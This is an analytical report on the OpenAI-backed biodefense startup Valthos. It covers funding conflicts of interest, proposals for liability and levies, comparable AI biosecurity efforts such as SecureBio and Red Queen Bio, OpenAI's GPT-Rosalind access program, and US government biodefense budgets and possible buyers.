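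The Foundation plans to fund independent testing of AI models, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. This could worsen the independence problem, because the money would go directly to those who evaluate OpenAI's products, without the separation that protects SecureBio's AI team.

Valthos received an equity investment from OpenAI rather than a grant, and there is no public sign that it evaluates OpenAI's models, so it has no known test results to soften. Its executives still have some reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI, because they may want its support in a later funding round. They also have a commercial reason to emphasize the threat, since governments that fear AI-enabled attacks are more likely to buy biodefense software. The more plausible bias is that Valthos will often talk about the danger but rarely ask AI companies to stop adding to it.

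### Who gains if Valthos succeeds?

The OpenAI Startup Fund initially invested outside investors' money, not OpenAI's own. It launched in late 2021 and had $175 million in commitments by May 2023, with Microsoft among the investors, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). The fund's legal owner was Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rather than OpenAI or its nonprofit. The company described this as a temporary arrangement to get started quickly.

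Altman later handed control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage it since 2021, The Decoder reports. The fund had more than $325 million in gross assets by then. Tech Edition's *How OpenAI is shaping the future with its startup investments* reports another $114 million raised through five vehicles for particular deals, and also says the money came from outside investors. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a directory entry and a weaker source, lists a newer $400 million fund with OpenAI as its only investor.

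It is unclear which pool paid for the Valthos stake. If it was the original fund, most of any profit on that stake would go to outside investors, and some would probably go to the fund's managers. Microsoft could gain twice, because it also owns about 27% of OpenAI. If OpenAI's own money was involved, OpenAI would profit directly from sales of protection against a risk it helps create. Valthos's founders and its other two investors would gain in either case.

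People at a lab can also have a personal financial interest in such deals. Altman and OpenAI board member Nicole Seligman were due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio because they had invested in its parent company. According to Seetharaman, OpenAI said that neither took part in approving the deal and that its chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict reviewed it. No similar holdings in Valthos are publicly known.

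### Are the sums too small?

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to PitchBook (2026). It therefore spent about $12.7 billion, or $140 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI spends as much as Valthos's seed round in about five hours and as much as SecureBio's grant in about three. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the $12.7 billion includes the cost of serving customers as well as building more capable models. But the gap is so large that a more careful comparison would probably not change the conclusion.

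Manheim makes a broader version of this criticism in *$1 billion is not enough*. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion over a year, and he argues that it should spend tens of billions annually, given its wealth and its own beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* divides the $1 billion among life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programs, so biodefense would get only part of it. The total would still be a huge increase for the nonprofit, which listed $7.6 million in grants on its 2024 tax return.

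One reader replied that giving away $10 billion well is nearly impossible, because experienced grantmakers took years to reach $1 billion annually and a sudden influx of money attracts fraud. Manheim answered that established global health charities could absorb billions now, but agreed that a young field like AI safety is harder to fund well. Biodefense is somewhere in between, because promising research teams are scarce but a funder can buy respirators or clean-air equipment without finding one.

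Headline figures can also make support look larger than it is. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies are contributing up to £200 million to a new British biosecurity laboratory, but in credits and model access, not cash. Credits are useful to a laboratory that needs AI, but it can't use them to pay virologists, and they probably cost the donors less than their list price.

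### Liability or a levy instead of donations

When funding is voluntary, the developer decides how much to give, to whom, and when to stop. Liability would make the developer pay for harm it caused, giving it a financial reason to improve its safeguards or hold a model back. That addresses the complaint from Kaufman's colleagues more directly than any donation could. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix on liability for the biological risks of AI models.

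The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The liability provision might not apply to the case that worries biodefense planners most, in which a person deliberately uses a model to help plan an attack. Lawyers could argue over whether the harm came from the model's "unintended action" or from the user's crime. Proving that the model made a difference would be hard, and a pandemic could cost far more than any developer could pay. Compulsory insurance might help cover that cost, if insurers were willing to take on such a loss.

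A levy would raise money before anything went wrong. A government could charge large developers a share of their revenue or computing costs and have an independent body spend it on defense. A 1% levy on OpenAI's first-quarter revenue, for example, would have raised $57 million, more than three times SecureBio's grant. Recipients would no longer depend on the goodwill of a company they might need to criticize. Funding would also grow with the industry, which Red Queen Bio's founders consider essential because government budgets can't keep pace with AI.

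A levy would also have weaknesses. Developers could treat paying it as permission to continue, foreign companies might escape it, and public agencies can be slow to spend the money. The AI Safety Fund is a voluntary middle option that pools money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, which makes each recipient less dependent on one company. But Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at just over $10 million, less than the SecureBio grant.

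### What would confirm or weaken the objections

The charge that OpenAI funds defenses instead of showing restraint would be weaker if the company delayed or restricted a model because of biological risk while a competitor released a similar one. The Foundation could also help weaken the charge by disclosing when it uses its authority over safety decisions. Loosening safeguards to match a competitor would support the critics.

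Lobbying records would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI uses its biodefense funding as cover to avoid regulation. The objection would be much stronger if OpenAI cited Valthos or its own biodefense grants while opposing liability or mandatory testing, and weaker if it supported binding rules that cost it money.

Researchers could check whether funding softens criticism by comparing SecureBio's reports on OpenAI's models with its reports on other developers' models, and with government tests of the same systems. Evaluators could also publish their contracts and the share of their income that comes from AI companies. To show the scale of its biodefense funding, OpenAI could report its yearly cash spending separately from credits, alongside what it spends on developing models.

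Valthos could settle several questions by disclosing which OpenAI fund invested, how large the stake is, and whether the investment came with a board seat, access to company information, or discounted use of OpenAI's models. If Valthos starts testing those models, it will need the kind of separation that SecureBio has set up.

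## How Valthos compares with other AI biosecurity efforts and government programs

Most other groups working on biological threats have a narrower job than Valthos. Scharfman and Strahle divide biosecurity into delaying an attack, detecting it, withstanding it and combating it. Valthos works between detecting and combating, because it takes data that others have collected and designs countermeasures that others would test and make. It therefore avoids the cost of running laboratories and factories, but it has no drug, test or mask to sell, which are the products governments are used to buying.

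| Organization | Task | Known funding | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aclid | Screens DNA orders | $4 million seed round | A few dozen DNA sellers as customers |
| SecureDNA | Screens DNA orders | Nonprofit, total unclear | Uses OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model in screening |
| Fourth Eon | Screens DNA orders by likely function | Free use of GPT-Rosalind, total unclear | Early tests with GPT-Rosalind |
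| SecureBio's detection team | Sequences wastewater and nasal swabs | $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, plus other donors | Detected measles in Hawaii and West Nile virus in Missouri |
| Valthos | Interprets threats and updates countermeasure designs | $30 million seed round | None so far |
| Red Queen Bio | Designs and tests antibodies | $36 million | First clinical trials planned for 2027 |
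| Blueprint Biosecurity | Supports far-UVC and other ways to clean air | Nonprofit, total unclear | Published work on germ-killing vapors |

### Screening, detection and clean air

Aclid, SecureDNA and Fourth Eon try to keep dangerous DNA away from people who shouldn't have it. Screening software has traditionally compared each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In late 2025, researchers showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that most commercial programs missed them, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fourth Eon therefore tries to judge what a sequence would do, even if it doesn't closely resemble anything in a database. Valthos faces a similar scientific problem when it characterizes a sequence from a sewage sample, so the two companies could become competitors or each other's customers.

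Screening companies have one commercial advantage over Valthos because a law could create their market very quickly, while nobody is proposing a law that would make people buy forecasts of how viruses will change. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen. A 2025 executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In June 2026, Sam Altman joined an open letter supporting mandatory screening.

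SecureBio is well ahead of Valthos in showing that its detection work finds things. By November 2025 it was sampling at 31 sites in 19 American cities and producing about 60 billion pairs of short genetic readings a week. It detected West Nile virus in wastewater from an area of Missouri that turned out to have confirmed cases. SecureBio is also working on a model that separates harmless unknown microbes from ones that might infect people, which overlaps with the first part of Valthos's work. SecureBio can keep testing that model on new data because it sequences its own samples, while Valthos depends on others to share data.

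The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has collected samples from air travelers and aircraft for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It has also worked with OpenAI on laboratory automation. In February 2026 the two companies reported that an automated lab driven by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40% (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). People still prepared the samples, so the saving reflects the whole setup and not just the model. Cheaper lab work of this kind would help any company with many designs to test.

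Blueprint Biosecurity supports work on far-UVC lamps and on glycol vapors, which kill airborne germs, probably by drying them out. Both should work against any airborne pathogen, so nobody has to identify it first or predict its next mutation. Buyers are hard to find because a building's owner pays while everyone who breathes the air benefits, and because it is very hard to measure how many infections a lamp in a public place has prevented.

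### Red Queen Bio

Red Queen Bio is the closest comparison to Valthos, since both are young companies with OpenAI funding and an interest in countermeasure design. But Red Queen does much more of the physical work itself. *Red Queen Bio is using AI to design antibodies for future viruses* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company designs antibodies with AI, grows cells to produce them, tests them in the laboratory, and feeds the results back into its models. It looks for antibodies that bind very tightly to a virus, because tighter binding allows a smaller dose, so a given supply can protect more people.

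Red Queen has raised $36 million, including the $15 million round that OpenAI led in 2025. Its first targets are bird flu and other influenza viruses, and it hopes to move on to coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox. The company says it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens and never conducts dangerous gain-of-function research. That answers part of Samin's complaint, though people could disagree about which experiments count as dangerous.

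A government could stockpile a flu antibody, and a clinical trial would give outsiders a result to judge. Valthos has no equivalent milestone ahead of it. But viruses can mutate until an antibody no longer recognizes them, as the Omicron variant did with the early antibody treatments for COVID-19. A reliable forecast of such mutations would help Red Queen target parts of a virus that can't easily change, so Valthos might do better as a supplier to antibody companies than as a rival.

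### The AI companies' own programs

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026 through a trusted access program. It limited access to organizations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In late May it added Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers of defensive tools free use of the model. It also opened GPT-Rosalind to some public health and biodefense agencies in the United States and allied countries.

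Developers apply through a form described in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. They have to explain who is involved, what they will build or study, where and when the work will happen, and how they will share the results. They also have to answer questions about biosecurity and who will have access to the model. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and does not give unsuccessful applicants detailed feedback.

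No public body oversees these choices. Buntz points out that the program began just over a week after President Trump postponed an executive order on government review of powerful AI models before release, leaving OpenAI to set its own terms. The company still treats vetting as a safety measure, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

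The launch partners cover several parts of biodefense. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA use the model for DNA screening, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how it could help scientists find better countermeasure candidates and connect simulations with experiments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to build it into a system for screening altered enzymes. CEPI got access for its 100 Days Mission, including work on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda caused by a strain with no licensed vaccine.

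OpenAI's launch announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, doesn't mention Valthos, and there is no public sign that Valthos has joined the program since. This is a bit odd, because OpenAI had invested in the company seven months earlier and wanted projects on early detection and countermeasures. One plausible reason is that OpenAI expects participants to license or distribute their work for maximum public benefit, which fits poorly with selling closed software. Valthos also may not need the program, because eligible organizations worldwide have been able to get GPT-Rosalind through ordinary trusted access since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), with published prices from October 5.

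Constantin notes that Google DeepMind launched its own AI biosecurity program in July 2026. Stan reports that the company will also join research projects at Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab and may provide its Gemini and science models.

The British lab could matter more to Valthos than either company's program, because the first two jobs Stan lists for it closely match Valthos's own: spotting unfamiliar threats sooner and helping researchers develop vaccines and treatments faster. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money. The lab will be an independent nonprofit working with Britain's health security agency, defense laboratory and medicines regulator, connections that a New York startup would struggle to match. But the government named no director, site or start date when it announced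 the lab in October, so Valthos has some time before it has to compete with the lab or sell to it.

### What governments do that Valthos cannot

In the United States, the federal government does much of the work of paying for trials, buying and storing doses, and getting them to patients. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) funds late-stage development, with a budget of roughly $1 billion a year. Project BioShield buys finished countermeasures, and the Strategic National Stockpile holds supplies for emergencies. At the Pentagon, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency works to prevent and reduce biological threats abroad, while the Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops protection for troops.

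Governments also run the surveillance that Valthos depends on. The CDC's wastewater system, set up in September 2020, has 500 to 600 sites. They test for COVID-19, influenza A and RSV, and about 80% also test for measles, H5N1 bird flu and mpox. Valthos's software would have much more data to analyze if more of those sites used metagenomic sequencing, which can detect viruses that aren't on a preset list.

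BioWatch, a Homeland Security program that samples the air in major cities, shows how hard it can be to act on detections. Technicians collect its filters daily, and results can take up to 36 hours. More than 7 million tests have produced 149 detections of naturally occurring pathogens and none of an attack. The department reasonably says these are not false positives, because the organisms were present, but officials still had to work out each time whether they meant an attack. Software that could determine this quickly would be valuable, which is probably the best argument for a company in Valthos's position.

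The White House tried to cut most of these programs in its fiscal 2026 budget request. The two Pentagon rows below compare that request with the one for 2025.

| Program | Change requested for 2026 | Outcome in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Down $361 million, about 36% | Slight increase |
| Project BioShield | Down $100 million | Slight increase |
| CDC | Down about $5.4 billion, roughly half | No cut |
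| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Down $150 million, to $708 million | Unclear |
| Chemical and Biological Defense Program | Down $46 million, to $1.61 billion | Unclear |

The request for fiscal 2027, released in April, is more favorable to countermeasures. Buntz reports that it spares both the national stockpile and work on countermeasures. But it would cut $356 million from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, BARDA's parent agency, and end a program that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. Congress could reject those cuts too. If it accepted them, the government would keep buying medicines but spend less on the hospitals that have to administer them.

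### The gaps in American biodefense

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former senior policymakers, added AI to its list of biodefense technology priorities in July 2026. It wants investment in disease surveillance and forecasting, countermeasure discovery, and tools for tracing the origin of a biological agent. Valthos could plausibly sell products in the first two areas. The Commission also says the country has "woefully underinvested" in testing AI models for biological risks, and that no federal law requires developers to do such testing before release.

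The Commission bases part of its case on a finding that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. This is worrying, but it covers written plans, not the laboratory work that most beginners failed at in the Hong trial. The Commission's recommendations don't depend much on this finding, since better surveillance and faster countermeasures would also help in natural outbreaks. Its update doesn't estimate what the recommendations would cost, so it is more useful for identifying needs than for predicting contracts.

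Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, in their August report for Harvard's Belfer Center, give more detail on how the government should pay for detection and response. They propose a national monitoring system with legally required levels of geographic coverage and detection speed. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would support it over several years, give matching grants to states, and release emergency money automatically. The proposal addresses the lack of an agreed threshold in the United States at which a worrying detection triggers funding for countermeasures. McMahon has made a similar complaint.

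The report also recommends a reserve of private companies that the government could call on in an emergency, modeled on the government's arrangement for borrowing commercial aircraft. The reserve would cover discovery and design as well as manufacturing, so it could include a software company. Another proposal, a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience, would characterize threats continuously and speed up countermeasure development. Valthos does similar work, so the institute could become a major customer or a subsidized competitor.

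Some of the people behind these proposals have a stake in the field. Shankar Sundaram, a contributing author of the Belfer report, directs the Livermore program that works with OpenAI, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues credit him with the work on building a national data facility. Such ties are a reason to want an independent estimate of the costs and benefits, though they don't make the advice wrong, since few people understand the subject without working in it.

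### Who would pay Valthos?

Governments are the natural buyers of biodefense because preventing a pandemic helps everyone, including people who paid nothing. That makes Valthos dependent on customers whose plans can change quickly. Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for 2026, but a startup that hires in expectation of a contract can't count on Congress to do that every year. The administration can also change what a program funds, as when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. pulled $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines.

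McMahon has said Valthos will apply principles she learned at Palantir about working with officials and commercial customers. But Palantir built its government business while US homeland security spending was rising from $16 billion to $69 billion after the September 11 attacks. Biodefense budgets, by contrast, are roughly steady. A similar surge might not come until after a serious biological attack or another severe pandemic. If so, Valthos would have to survive until then, with a working product and good government relationships.

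How long Valthos could wait for customers depends mostly on how fast it hires. Assuming, for illustration, that each employee costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, a staff of ten would cost $4 million a year and the $30 million would last seven and a half years. With 40 employees, it would last less than two.

Even a disaster might not help Valthos as much as investors hope. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US biodefense spending rose from about $700 million to about $4 billion in a year, and it peaked at nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of that money went to defending against another anthrax attack. Emergent BioSolutions, then the only maker of the licensed anthrax vaccine, won several contracts worth around $1 billion or more each. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that its vaccine had taken up nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget for a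 decade. If the government again buys products against the most recent attack, a company selling general-purpose software could easily miss out on the spending.

Valthos can find federal biodefense money without waiting for a disaster, although most recent spending still goes to physical products. In August, BARDA raised its prize for antiviral drugs from $100 million to $150 million. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) lists nine winners, mostly universities and research institutes, which will get $2.5 million each. The aim is to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses, including chikungunya's. Valthos could help a contestant choose promising targets, but the prize rewards drug candidates, so Valthos would probably earn a small share at best.

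In September, the Pentagon awarded ATCC, a supplier of biological materials, a ten-year, $99 million contract to manage the military's vaccines and drugs, according to The Biotech Times' *ATCC wins $99m DOW contract to manage military medical countermeasures* (2026). That work is also quite different from threat-analysis software. A closer comparison is an agreement that lets the National Institutes of Health (NIH) send money to the Pentagon to contract for biodefense research until 2036. NIH's *Interagency Agreement* includes technologies for "detection, threat assessment, physical protection" and rapid analysis of new threats, but it doesn't commit a specific sum.

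Valthos's most promising opportunity may be VEDDER, an Army accelerator for biological and other defense technologies. The Army planned to choose up to three nonprofits to run it, each with as much as $95 million over five years, which would then fund smaller companies. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches $95 million biotech accelerator* (2026), the Army wants more than 70% of the agreements to go to companies that are new to major Pentagon contracts. It also wants the nonprofits to sign funding agreements within 10 to 15 days of finding a promising company. Companies would keep the technology they brought with them and could sell their new prototypes to civilian customers. Valthos appears to be the kind of company the Army wants, and winning an agreement would be the first public evidence that a government customer values its software.

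Commercial customers could give Valthos a steadier income. Drug companies already spend heavily on vaccines and antibodies that lose their effect as viruses change, so they have a financial reason to buy good forecasts of those changes even if there is never a biological attack. A vaccine maker could also test a forecast against the next flu season before signing a larger contract. But paying customers would influence what Valthos builds, which is a danger for biodefense. Drug companies would mostly want help with flu, COVID-19 and perhaps cancer, which have large markets and plenty of data. A company that depended on them might have little reason to spend scarce staff time on an engineered virus that may never appear.
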